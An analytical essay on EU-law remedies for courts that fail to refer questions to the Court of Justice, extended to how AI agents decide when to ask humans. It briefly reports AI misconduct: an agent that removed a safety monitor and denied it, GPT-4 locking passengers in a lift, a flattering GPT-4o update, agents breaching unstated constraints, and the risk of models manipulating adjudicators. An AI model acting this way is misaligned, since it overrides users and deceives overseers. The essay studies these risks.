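| Complaint to Strasbourg | A party that asked for a reference | Missing or inadequate reasons | A ruling against the state | Seven findings from 2014 to 2023 |

### Damages from the state

The first of these remedies goes back to *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Köbler, Case C-224/01* (2003). Gerhard Köbler, a professor in Innsbruck, applied in 1996 for a pay increment that Austria reserved for professors with 15 years' service at Austrian universities. He had enough years only if his time at universities in other member states counted. He argued that ignoring those years was indirect discrimination, and the dispute reached Austria's Supreme Administrative Court.

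That court did refer the question, in October 1997. It told the Court of Justice that the increment was an ordinary part of a professor's salary, not a loyalty bonus. In January 1998 the Court of Justice ruled in a German case that a similar pay rule was likely to breach the free movement of workers. Its registrar sent the Austrian judges a copy and asked whether they still needed an answer. They told the parties that the ruling seemed to settle the point in Köbler's favour. In June they withdrew the reference, decided that the increment was a loyalty bonus after all, and dismissed his claim. They had read the German ruling as saying that loyalty bonuses could justify such discrimination, which the Court of Justice had never decided.

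Köbler sued Austria for the lost money, and a civil court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice whether a state can be liable for a supreme court's judgment. Austria, France and the United Kingdom argued that it cannot, because final judgments must remain final and damages claims would undermine the authority and independence of judges. The British government added that if national courts may decide questions of EU law themselves, they will sometimes make mistakes that nobody can correct, and that everyone had always accepted this.

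The Court of Justice ruled that states can be liable for damages. The state pays them, not the judge, and the original judgment stands. The Court also said that one reason last-instance courts must refer questions is to prevent infringements of individuals' rights. In *Hoffmann-La Roche*, it had said the duty was meant to prevent divergent case law.

A claimant has to show three things:

- The court broke a rule of EU law that is meant to give rights to individuals.
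- The breach was sufficiently serious. For a court decision this means that the court "manifestly infringed the applicable law", which the Court expected to be exceptional.
- The breach directly caused the claimant's loss.

Judges decide whether a breach was manifest by considering how clear the rule was, whether the court broke it intentionally, whether the error was excusable, what the EU institutions had said, and whether the court ignored its duty to refer. A decision that plainly contradicts the Court of Justice's case law is always a serious enough breach. Only decisions of last-instance courts can make the state liable, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Tomášová* (2016).

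Köbler failed on the second condition and received no compensation. The Court of Justice found that the Austrian judges should have kept their reference, that neither acte clair nor acte éclairé applied, and that their answer was wrong. But the breach was not manifest, because neither legislation nor case law had settled whether a loyalty bonus could justify the discrimination, and the answer was not obvious. The judges had also dropped the reference only because they had misread the German ruling. The Commission agreed that they had clearly misread it, but considered the mistake excusable.

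Liability is hardest to establish in the cases where acte clair does the most damage. A court must refer a question if the answer isn't obvious, but that uncertainty also gives it a good excuse for getting the answer wrong. A claimant has a much better chance if the Court of Justice had already pointed to the right answer and the national court ignored it.

### The Air Atlantis workers

*Ferreira da Silva e Brito* shows how long even a strong claim can take. The charter airline Air Atlantis dismissed 97 of the claimants when it closed in 1993. The Portuguese Supreme Court held the dismissals lawful in 2009 without making a reference, and the Court of Justice found in 2015 that the Portuguese court should have made one.

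The workers' damages claim was also obstructed by a Portuguese law that allowed a claim over a court decision only after that decision had been set aside. Supreme Court judgments can be reviewed only in very few situations. The Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that a state may not impose this condition if meeting it is impossible in practice. The Court's press release was headlined *The Portuguese State will have to pay compensation to the employees* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2015), which suggested that the workers had won.

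They had not. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026), the Portuguese courts then dismissed the claim, partly because the 2015 ruling relied on case law that was more recent than the 2009 judgment. The workers brought an extraordinary appeal, and the Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether its own 2009 decision had been a sufficiently serious breach. The answer came on 8 September 2026, 33 years after the dismissals. The Court of Justice named three decisive factors:

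- The solution was already apparent from case law before 2009, and the Supreme Court had made several errors in interpreting EU law.
- The Supreme Court had departed from that case law without making a reference, although it had a duty to.
- It must have known that a reference then pending in Luxembourg was about the very approach it was taking.

These factors suggest that the breach was serious enough, but the Portuguese Supreme Court still has to confirm this and decide whether the breach caused the workers' loss.

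The first factor is hard to reconcile with the 2015 ruling, which based the duty to refer on the difficulty that courts across the EU had had with the concept. If so many judges found it difficult, the answer can hardly have been plain to all of them. The third factor is more persuasive, and it may matter more for other courts. In *X and van Dijk* the Court of Justice said that a supreme court need not wait for the answer to a lower court's reference. A supreme court that rules without waiting, and turns out to be wrong, now risks having the pending reference used as evidence that its mistake was inexcusable.

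The workers also depend on the institution that ruled against them in 2009. In December 2024, in a case brought by the company Vivacom Bulgaria, the Court of Justice ruled that EU law allows a supreme court to hear, at last instance, a damages claim over its own judgment, even when it is the defendant. Balieva reports that this applies only if the national rules and the handling of the case meet certain conditions. Fahringer (2023), in *The License to Kill Uniformity*, counts this arrangement among the main weaknesses of state liability, along with conditions for liability that claimants rarely meet.

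### A failure to refer is not enough

On the same day in September 2026, the Court of Justice rejected a shorter route to damages in *Statul Român*. A Romanian farmer had applied in 2007 for agricultural aid for 264.71 hectares. The authorities found only 180.62 hectares eligible and rejected the whole application. In 2012 the Court of Appeal in Bucharest dismissed his case and refused to refer a question about the EU regulation on checking such claims. He sued the state, and the same court, hearing the appeal in that case, asked the Court of Justice whether the refusal was enough to make Romania liable.

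The Court of Justice of the European Union said that it was not. A failure to refer can lead to liability only if the court also broke another EU rule that gives rights to individuals. The rule requiring precise identification of farmland exists to protect the EU's finances, so it gave the farmer no rights. He couldn't use a separate rule on excusable errors either, because of his conduct.

Austria had made a similar argument in *Köbler*, saying that the treaty article on references was not intended to give individuals rights. *A Dialogue of Unequals* (2019), a case note by a law lecturer at the University of Nantes, took the first *Ferreira da Silva* ruling as a sign that the Court of Justice would have disagreed. *Statul Român* supports Austria's position on the practical result.

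The ruling makes sense if damages are meant to compensate for loss. Someone whose case would have ended the same way after a reference has lost only the chance to get an answer from the Court of Justice. But the ruling also means that nobody can use a damages claim just to establish that a court broke its duty. Many EU rules protect public finances or other general interests, and courts that refuse to refer questions about those rules face no damages claims.

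### When the Commission sues

The Commission or another member state can bring an infringement action against a member state over a court's decision. The Commission first sends the government a formal notice and then a reasoned opinion. If it is still dissatisfied, it can go to the Court of Justice. This is awkward for the government, which has to answer for judges it may not instruct.

In *Commission v France* (2018), the Court of Justice found for the first time that a member state had broken EU law because one of its courts failed to refer a question. The court was the French Council of State, an early user of acte clair. France gave companies tax relief on dividends from French subsidiaries but not on dividends from foreign ones. In proceedings that began in 2001, the companies Accor and Rhodia demanded refunds. The Council of State referred the case, and in 2011 the Court of Justice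 found that the French rules broke EU law.

In December 2012 the Council of State had to decide how much to refund. This raised the new question of whether to take account of tax paid by a foreign subsidiary's own subsidiary. Less than a month earlier, the Court of Justice had ruled on that question in a British case, in a way that favoured the companies. The Council of State's legal adviser, the *rapporteur public*, considered the British tax system too different for that ruling to apply. The judges agreed and did not ask the Court of Justice again.

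After several complaints, the Commission sued France in July 2017. It lost on two points, the evidence that companies had to provide and a cap on refunds. But the Court of Justice held that the Council of State had been wrong about the subsidiaries' subsidiaries. It also held that the Council of State had breached its duty to refer, because the Council could not be certain that its reasoning would seem equally obvious to the Court of Justice.

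*A Dialogue of Unequals* points out the contrast with *Köbler*, where unclear law excused the Austrian court from liability. In the French case, the lack of clarity was itself enough to establish a breach. The Commission therefore has to prove less than a private claimant, although it can't obtain compensation for anyone.

Part of the reasoning in the French case was circular. The Commission argued that there must have been doubt about the earlier rulings because it read them differently from the Council of State. The Court of Justice's own disagreement with the Council of State also suggested doubt. But if later disagreement proves earlier doubt, a supreme court that turns out to be wrong was never entitled to decide alone. That is nearly true anyway, but evidence from before the Council of State ruled would have been more convincing, and some existed. French scholars had already said in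 2009 that the Court of Justice should decide this point.

Jean-Denis Combrexelle, president of the Council of State's litigation section, objected to the ruling in a law journal, writing that supreme courts should not be restricted to "interpreting the obvious". He had some reason to object, because the judges had already referred the case once and had considered the relevant rulings. But Advocate General Melchior Wathelet thought that a court that has already received an answer has an even stronger duty to ask again if it is unsure what that answer means.

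The conflict in the second case was much more open. An arbitration tribunal had ordered Romania to pay Swedish investors about €178 million for ending an investment scheme early. The Commission regarded the payment as unlawful state aid and prohibited it. On 19 February 2020 the UK Supreme Court nevertheless allowed the investors to enforce the award. It reasoned that the United Kingdom had joined the international convention on such awards before it joined the EU, so EU law did not prevent enforcement.

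*The United Kingdom has infringed EU law* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) states that the UK Supreme Court should have referred the question about the convention and had "seriously compromised the EU legal order". The United Kingdom had left the EU when its Supreme Court ruled, but EU law still applied to it until the end of 2020. The Court of Justice noted that the question was new in its case law, so the Supreme Court could hardly have relied on an earlier answer. The EU's General Court had annulled the Commission's decision, the Commission's appeal was pending, and the British judges had themselves acknowledged the risk of contradictory decisions.

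Despite the strong language, the case is a poor guide to closer ones. The United Kingdom did not submit a defence, so the Court of Justice gave judgment by default. The ruling also came more than four years after the country had left the EU, as Koutrakos observes in *The UK Supreme Court ‘seriously compromised the EU legal order’*. It could do little to change how British judges handle references.

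Infringement actions of this kind are extremely rare. In 2018, 36 years after *CILFIT*, Wathelet noted that the Commission had never before sued over a single failure to refer. Swedish last-instance courts alone refused about 135 requests for a reference between 2013 and 2021. The Commission decides which cases to pursue, and in the British case it was defending its own decision. Fahringer considers the procedure unsuitable by design as a remedy for individuals.

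A state that loses an infringement action must comply with the ruling without delay. If it does not, the Commission can return to the Court of Justice and ask for financial penalties. The Court can't annul the national judgment in such an action.

### Complaints to constitutional courts

A constitutional complaint can sometimes reopen the case itself. In its 2019 survey, the Court of Justice's research department found that refusals to refer could violate the national constitution in nine of the 28 countries: Austria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Germany, Hungary, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain. In Austria, the Supreme Court enforced this rule. Eight other countries, including Sweden and the Netherlands, had no constitutional court, and in most of the rest the constitutional court did not review ordinary judgments in this way.

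The German constitution provides that nobody may be removed from the jurisdiction of their lawful judge. Since 1986 the Federal Constitutional Court has treated the Court of Justice as a lawful judge for this purpose, so a German court that wrongly keeps a question to itself can violate the losing party's rights. But the Constitutional Court does not correct every mistake. It intervenes only if the court's handling of the duty was manifestly untenable, and its case law describes three typical situations:

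- The court doubted its own answer but did not consider making a reference.
- It deliberately departed from the Court of Justice's case law without asking again.
- The existing case law was incomplete, and the court went beyond any defensible assessment of whether it had to refer.

The Dutch Council of State's 2016 asylum judgment would probably have been vulnerable under such a test, because the judges admitted that the point was unsettled. A German court that gives a coherent but mistaken explanation is much less vulnerable. Even unexplained refusals can survive national review. SUD.UA's *If a national court refuses to refer to the EU Court* (2026) reports that Germany lost *Gondert* in Strasbourg because its courts had not explained why they did not refer.

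Most of the other constitutional courts also focus on whether the refusal to refer was reasoned or arbitrary, but some are stricter than others. The Spanish Constitutional Court is stricter when a last-instance court sets aside a Spanish law because it conflicts with EU law. The last-instance court may do this without a reference only if the interpretation objectively raises "no doubts". This rule protects parliament's legislation from overconfident judges, but it targets the less common kind of mistake. In Petrić's study, national courts were right far more often when they favoured EU law than when they restricted it.

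The Czech Constitutional Court is more lenient than the Slovenian one about the *CILFIT* conditions. It has also accepted that a national court need not refer a question to the Court of Justice if the question arises from a unique situation with no wider importance for EU law. This ground is close to what Bobek later proposed, but it is not one of the three *CILFIT* exceptions.

Constitutional courts in Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain have gone further and asked or ordered an ordinary court to make a reference. This is the most effective remedy for a losing party, because the question reaches the Court of Justice while the answer can still change the result. The Court's researchers described such orders as occasional and gave no success rates, so we can't tell from their survey whether a complaint is more likely to succeed in Slovakia than in Germany.

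### Why the threshold is so high

Final judgments protect the winning side as well as the courts. If a supreme court misreads a directive and wrongly rules for a company against its workers, the company did not cause the error and may have relied on the judgment for years. Damages leave the judgment in place because the state pays, but the workers then have to bring a new case and prove a serious breach and a resulting loss.

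Another reason is that most of the reviewing courts have no final say on EU law. A constitutional court would have to interpret the EU rule itself to decide whether an answer was beyond reasonable doubt, and it might then have to refer the question. It can much more easily see that a judgment contains no explanation or contradicts a Court of Justice ruling. The Strasbourg court is in the same position.

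These remedies therefore work best against courts that admit doubt, give no reasons or openly ignore existing case law. They work poorly when a judge was sincerely but wrongly sure, and hardly at all when nobody noticed that there was a question to refer. They also give judges a reason to be less candid, since the Dutch Council of State's admission was the best evidence against it, and the court would have been safer writing that the answer was clear.

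*A Dialogue of Unequals* defends damages claims and infringement actions mainly as a deterrent, a "sword of Damocles" over last-instance judges. A Belgian judge told researchers that a threatened damages claim made a reference more likely, which is a little evidence that the deterrent works. But it can influence only judges who suspect they might be wrong. It is also weak if judges know how rarely such claims succeed, and they do not pay for their mistakes themselves.

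### Proposals for stronger review

The obvious way to close the gap is to let the losing party complain to the Court of Justice that the national court should have made a reference. The party would have to complain soon after the judgment, and the Court of Justice would decide whether one of the three exceptions applied. If none did, it could answer the question and require the national court to reconsider the case. Unlike a damages claim, the complaint could succeed without a manifest error, and it would be decided by the court that has the final say on what EU law means.

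The first objection is that there would be too many complaints. The Dutch Council of State's immigration chamber issues roughly 2,350 summary judgments a year. If one in ten led to a complaint, the Court of Justice would receive about 235 new cases a year from that chamber alone, equal to about 40% of all the references it received in 2025. Losing parties would have little reason not to complain, especially if a complaint postponed a tax bill or a deportation.

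The Court of Justice could use a filter to limit the number of complaints it examines in full, as it already does for some appeals from the General Court. *Remling* has made this easier, because national judgments must now state which exception applies and why. The Court could reject most complaints on the basis of those reasons and examine only the doubtful ones. But someone would still have to read every complaint, and a well-written excuse could mislead the Court as easily as it misleads a constitutional court.

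Supreme courts would also object that such a complaint is effectively an appeal. The reference procedure depends on cooperation, and judges who expect the Court of Justice to review their refusals may become more hostile to it, or refer trivial questions to be safe. This objection has weakened because the Court already assesses refusals in damages cases and infringement actions. The practical obstacle is greater, because the treaties give private parties no right to bring such a complaint, and the member states would probably have to amend them unanimously. Governments that argued in *Köbler* against compensation for supreme courts' errors are unlikely to support such an amendment.

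A milder version would avoid reopening old disputes by leaving the original judgment final and correcting the law only for future cases. That would serve the purpose the Court of Justice gave in *Hoffmann-La Roche*, since the mistaken reading could no longer spread. But the losing party would gain nothing and have little reason to pay a lawyer, so a public body would probably have to bring the complaint.

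The other long-standing proposal is for the EU itself to join the European Convention on Human Rights. Parties can already complain to the Strasbourg court about unexplained refusals because all EU member states belong to the Convention. Accession would let people bring complaints against the EU as well. A 2013 draft agreement also provided that if no national court, including the supreme court, had referred a question about an EU rule, the Court of Justice could in certain cases still examine the rule before the Strasbourg court decided on it.

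The Court of Justice found that agreement incompatible with the EU treaties in 2014, partly because it saw a threat to its exclusive role in interpreting EU law. Fahringer cites the rejection as evidence of how protective the Court is of that role. Accession would in any case help with only a small share of wrong refusals, because the extra step in the 2013 draft concerned whether EU rules respect human rights. Most questions that supreme courts decline to refer concern other matters, such as a tax exemption or a customs heading. For those, Strasbourg would still check only whether the national court had given adequate reasons.

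## How AI systems decide whether to ask a human

Like a supreme court, an AI model usually decides for itself whether it has to ask. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, have published the rules they want their models to follow. Researchers can test models much more easily than courts, because they can give a model the same unclear task as often as they like and watch what it does.

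### When a model is supposed to ask

OpenAI publishes its rules for models in a document called the *Model Spec*. Many of them concern agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) had different rules for different kinds of doubt.

| Situation | What the model was supposed to do | What it had to judge for itself |
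|---|---|---|
| The user's intent is unclear | Give a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask "as appropriate" | Whether the intent is unclear enough to ask |
| An agent is unsure about the user's goals or values | Err on the side of caution and keep irreversible costs low | Whether it is unsure |
| An instruction doesn't fit what the user seems to want, may contain a slip, or may come from someone else | Lean towards asking before any potentially costly action | Whether something is wrong, and what counts as costly |
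| A file or web page contains instructions that the user may have intended but that could have serious side effects | Ask | How likely and how serious both are |
| The agent can't finish the task within the agreed limits | Tell the user and seek approval | Very little, if the limits are in writing |

The last row is the main exception to agents judging for themselves when to ask. Before a long task, the agent and the user were supposed to settle what the agent may do, what it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, an assistant that has to book a business trip to London first proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. If it then finds only more expensive flights, it has to go back to the user, even if it is sure the user would pay. Ordinary software can also check a spending limit, whereas the rules in all the other rows work only if the model notices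 the doubt.

OpenAI also told its models to assume that users have the goals of an average, reasonable person, and to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". It warned that users who have to confirm every small step may get used to confirming everything. This is a serious concern because habitual approval offers no protection when an agent proposes something harmful.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Under the new text, a model should check with the user if it expects that the user might not endorse a request on reflection. It can point out that someone may regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its forecast of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. It should also speak up if it disagrees with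 a decision or sees signs that human oversight has failed. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German IT news site KIberblick, gives a more general rule that the model should state its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, if something is unclear or sensitive or an action is expensive. An agent that pays invoices automatically should therefore ask before paying one whose bank details have changed.

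Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. The invoice example does have an obvious answer, since changed bank details are a well-known sign of fraud and almost anyone would ask about them. He also regrets that OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects to a level that users can override, though this may change little in practice.

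OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and that they must remain faithful to human intent and oversight. As a model's judgment improves, it will more often have a defensible reason not to ask a human.

*Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic published in its current form in January 2026, is written mainly for Claude and relies more on judgment than on separate rules. Anthropic accepts that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on a long task, so it wants Claude to look for ways to reduce the delay, such as asking a question and continuing with other work while it waits, or making choices that people can easily see and reverse. Claude should be especially careful before a destructive action, because that is when a pause is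 most likely to be worthwhile. If Claude disagrees with an instruction, it may raise the concern in the conversation, suggest an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline. Here too, Claude decides whether an action is destructive or a concern is worth raising.

For both companies, whether a model should ask depends largely on how much damage a mistake could do. A court of last instance with a reasonable doubt, by contrast, must refer the question even if the dispute is about a three-dollar electricity bill. A model with the same doubt may guess if the mistake would be easy to undo. This makes sense for most tasks, but it gives weak protection when a choice between values causes no visible damage.

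Suppose a charity tells an agent to shortlist applicants for its hardship fund without saying whether to prioritize the poorest applicants or those a grant would help most. The agent doesn't delete or spend anything, and the charity can easily change the list. The agent could pick either order without noticing that it had made a value judgment for the charity. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the agent should be cautious if it is unsure about the charity's values, but it would not be unsure if it never noticed the choice.

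These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude and promises to be open about the differences. These differences can be large. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' specifications, cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering.

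### How often models ask when a task is unclear

Researchers usually test whether models ask a human by taking a complete task and removing part of it or making that part vague, so they know exactly what is missing. Nobody has that knowledge about the questions of EU law that national courts decide without asking the Court of Justice.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on incomplete workplace tasks, with a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2 asked its first question after 43% of its actions on average, and Claude after 50%. By then, an agent may already have done a lot of work based on a wrong assumption.

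Even a perfect agent might not have asked in every session, since an agent can sometimes find a missing detail in a file or make an assumption that any user would accept. This makes the 52% figure hard to judge. The zero is easier to interpret, because all 100 tasks were incomplete and a model that considered each one on its merits would probably have asked at least once.

A model can also ask too much. *LHAW* (2026), which produced incomplete tasks of this kind, used a language model to look for faults in the questions that agents put to a simulated user. It judged that GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than necessary in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. Google's Gemini models had the opposite fault most often, asking for too little in 31% of such trials. Across all models, agents asked for too little in 26% of such trials, and in 48% of those where they went on to fail the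 task. Poor questions may have caused some of those failures, though hard tasks could also cause both. The percentages exclude every trial in which a model asked nothing, so they miss the clearest cases of asking too little.

Training can reduce the number of unnecessary questions an AI system asks. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere trained a model called CLARITI to ask about incomplete programming tasks before starting work. They rewarded questions that were relevant to the task and that a user could answer. CLARITI performed as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. About two of GPT-5's five questions were therefore not needed for that result, at least with a simulated user.

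GPT-5.2 asked more often than the other two models in the first test and more often than it needed to in the second. A high rate of questions is not a good measure of a model's judgment, just as a high number of references is not a good measure of a national court's.

### The questions agents don't think to ask

The largest of these tests, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), separates different kinds of missing information. It adapts 48 computer tasks, such as setting a folder's access permissions or writing a sales report. Each task has one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the programs that supply a model with information and carry out its actions), for a total of 20,160 runs.

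When the goal was unclear, agents completed the task 57.2 percentage points less often than with full instructions. When the context was unclear, for instance because nobody had said which data source was authoritative, they processed a lot more text without succeeding more often. When the constraints were unclear, they completed the task only 2.1 points less often, but obeyed the intended constraints 73.0 points less often.

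In one scheduling task, the complete instructions told the agent not to open certain protected information. One incomplete version omitted that prohibition, and another forbade only clearly secret material and described the tools for reading user profiles as useful resources. An agent that opened a prohibited source failed the constraint check, even if its schedule was perfect.

Part of the 73 points follows from the design of the test, because agents were not told the rule they were expected to obey. The figure measures how often they did something the user would not have wanted, whether or not they were to blame. However, they could have asked whether they were allowed to open the profiles.

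To find out how much asking would have helped, Huang and colleagues made an estimate, because nobody answered the agents' questions during the test. They took every run in which an agent had asked something and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The estimated gain in the success rate is then

gain = *r* × (*F* − *J*),

where *r* is the share of runs with a question, *J* is the success rate that the agents actually achieved in those runs, and *F* is the success rate they would have achieved with complete instructions. If an agent asks in 20% of its runs, succeeds in 10% of those, and would have succeeded in 70% of them with full information, the gain is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points. An agent that never asks gains nothing, however badly it does.

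By this estimate, answers to the agents' questions would have helped them complete unfinished work but would not have prevented most constraint violations. The estimate assumes that every question gets a complete answer, so most of the violations probably happened in runs where the agent asked nothing. These agents seem to have asked mainly when they were stuck. An agent has nothing definite to do when its goal is unclear, but it can keep working under an unclear constraint without noticing that there is anything to ask, just as a court can decide a point of EU law without noticing it.

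The rate of questions and the estimated gain both varied more between harnesses than between models. A rule in the Model Spec or in Claude's constitution therefore can't fully control whether an agent asks, because that depends partly on the harness, which is software that the model's developer may not have written.

### Whether models read the same rule alike

Under the *CILFIT* test, a court must be convinced that other courts would find the answer just as obvious. Researchers can check the equivalent for AI models directly by giving several of them the same rule and the same case.

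He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. They asked a panel of models whether a response complied with a written principle, and measured the panel's disagreement as entropy. For a yes-or-no verdict, if a share *p* of the panel says yes, the entropy is

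*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

It is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they split evenly. With one dissenter on a panel of ten, it is already about 0.47.

Such disagreement affects how models turn out, because some developers use models to apply written principles during training. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, a model criticises draft responses against a principle, and later a model judges which of two responses fits a principle better. The developers then train on the results. If the model reads "harm" as physical injury in one case and includes damage to someone's reputation in the next, the trained model learns from inconsistent verdicts. According to He and colleagues, some principles are too vague to give clear guidance, such as one that favours whatever is "less risky for humanity in the long run". Others contradict each other. When Anthropic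 collected principles from about 1,000 American adults, one proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that developers should not train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

Researchers tried two remedies borrowed from law. One was to rewrite ambiguous rules until the models disagreed less, much as a government agency turns a vague statute into detailed regulations. The other was to give the models principles for interpreting the rules, like those courts use. Both reduced disagreement significantly. This makes models more predictable, but not necessarily more faithful to what the rule's drafters meant. Whoever rewrites a rule may remove an ambiguity by choosing the wrong meaning, and models that learned from similar text may agree on the same mistake.

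The study also includes an older, much simpler experiment in which GPT-4 had to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, by failing to act, to let one come to harm. A passenger told the model that the city was locked down because of a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed unaware of this asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later released them on the grounds that keeping them there would do more harm than good.

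This is a single conversation with a model that is now far out of date, but it is a useful illustration because the first law plainly supports two readings here. The model could protect the couple from the virus or refrain from imprisoning them, and it chose without asking anyone. An answer can look obvious to someone who considers only one reading of a rule, as it would to the judge in Vilnius who reads only the Lithuanian text. He and colleagues measured whether models disagree about a rule. They did not measure whether a model can tell that others would disagree with its reading, which it would need to do to know when to ask.

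### Questions of values

None of these studies measured how often models ask about an unsettled question of values. The clarification tests come closest when a constraint is removed from the instructions, but the designers had already decided what that constraint was. The hardship fund has no complete version of the instructions to compare against, because the charity's board may never have discussed who should come first. Researchers would have to decide which questions the agent should have asked, and they could easily disagree. They would also have to ask the people responsible what they would have chosen, and count how often that differed from the choice the agent made without asking.

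How often a model guesses at facts it doesn't know is only indirect evidence of whether it will ask a human about questions of values. Developers can train a model to decline factual questions it is likely to get wrong, because those questions have correct answers. They have no answer key for ranking applicants to the hardship fund. A model could avoid guessing at dates and chemical formulas and still rank the applicants without consulting anyone. Another model might guess at obscure facts but have learned to consult people about anything that looks like a moral choice.

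OpenAI tests how well its models follow its own rules, the Model Spec, using a set of tests called Model Spec Evals (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Such tests are most useful where OpenAI already knows which behaviour it wants, and less useful for questions it has left open.

The existing data also don't reveal why a model stayed silent. It may have missed the issue, been wrongly sure of the answer, or had doubts and carried on, and in all three cases it asks no question. Huang and colleagues kept detailed records of what their agents did, but they searched them for explicit requests, not for unspoken doubts. Asking the model afterwards is not reliable. In October 2026, as Constantin notes, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

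Another gap is that the agents in these clarification tests put their questions to simulated users or got no reply at all. Real users are busy, may not know the answer, and may approve whatever the agent suggests, as OpenAI feared. A test with a simulated user can't measure how many questions a person will read carefully before starting to click "yes" without reading. The clarification rates are also for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which their developers have since replaced, and the newer models may ask more or less often.

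## Which lessons from the courts carry over to AI

Several researchers already compare AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, to judging. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) uses theories of how judges decide cases to consider how models should apply written principles. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) proposed using past decisions to guide both people and models where written principles are ambiguous. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of the field by Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), notes that employees and other agents sometimes have a legal duty to ask the person they act for to clarify an instruction.

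The reference procedure hardly appears in this literature. One exception is *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022), which proposes a hierarchy of human commissions to decide whether an AI system's behaviour would violate basic rights, such as the right to life. Lower commissions could ask higher ones about new principles, much as national courts ask the Court of Justice. An AI system that was unsure whether its plan was permissible would choose a safer plan or ask humans. But the paper mentions preliminary rulings only in passing, so what four decades of acte clair mean for AI must mostly be inferred from separate evidence about courts and models.

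### What courts and AI systems have in common

A court of last instance and an AI agent both decide for themselves whether they are in enough doubt to ask, and outsiders seldom learn about the questions they did not ask. The court also has to predict what other courts would find obvious, and the agent has to predict what its users would want. Neither finds out at the time if its prediction is wrong.

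Courts of last instance must ask because their mistakes spread through the courts below them. A widely used model's mistakes can spread in a different way, because it may handle the same kind of question for thousands of organisations. If it puts the poorest applicants first whenever a charity hasn't said how to rank applicants to its hardship fund, thousands of charities could end up with the same policy although none of their boards chose it. On an unsettled question of values that keeps coming up, the model is therefore more like a supreme court than an employee, whose wrong guess usually affects one employer. The employee is the better comparison when the model faces an ordinary unclear instruction.

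### Where the comparison breaks down

A supreme court that wrongly fails to refer a question still has legal authority to decide the case, but an AI system has no such authority of its own. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with government agencies, argues that trade-offs between values need democratic legitimation, which no technical system can supply, however capable. It warns of "values laundering", in which an apparently neutral system hides a choice that people should have made. On this view, an agent that correctly predicts what the charity's board would have chosen may still have done something wrong by not asking. This view seems too strict for small choices, which a board can delegate to an agent as it would to a caseworker. It is more convincing when the board never knew there was a choice to delegate.

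It is also less clear whom an AI system should ask. National courts ask the Court of Justice, whose answer binds 27 countries. A charity's board can decide how to spend its own money, but the user, the company offering the chatbot, its developer and the legislature may all claim a say in how frankly a chatbot should discuss assisted dying. Kolt and colleagues think law can partly solve this problem, because people who disagree about whether an act is right can often still use a legal process to settle whether it is lawful. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) suggests that people can agree on how a rule applies to concrete cases even when they disagree about values. Both ideas help, but they leave many questions open. For example, the law will often allow the charity to rank its applicants either way.

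The person who answers may also be easy to influence. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that an AI system trained to satisfy human adjudicators would have an incentive to manipulate them, which they call a serious open problem. They suggest giving the adjudicators AI tools and letting them revise a judgment later, when they may be better able to detect deception. The Court of Justice doesn't depend only on the court that wrote the question for information, but a person answering an agent's question may see only what the agent shows them.

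Researchers can test an AI model in a way that nobody can test a supreme court. They can have it decide the same case thirty times with one fact changed and no memory of the earlier attempts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated investigator that looks for odd behaviour, edits the prompt and samples new responses. In one example, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had probably caused it. A full investigation cost about $1 to $2.

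Reruns could even reveal a question that an agent never noticed. Suppose an agent draws up a shortlist from the same hardship-fund applicants 30 times. In 18 runs it puts the poorest first, and in the other 12 it puts first those whom a grant would help most. The instructions evidently left that choice open, even if the agent never mentioned it in its logs. But if the agent makes the same choice all 30 times, the operator can't tell whether the instructions settled the question or the agent just has a fixed habit.

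### Reviewers who have to agree

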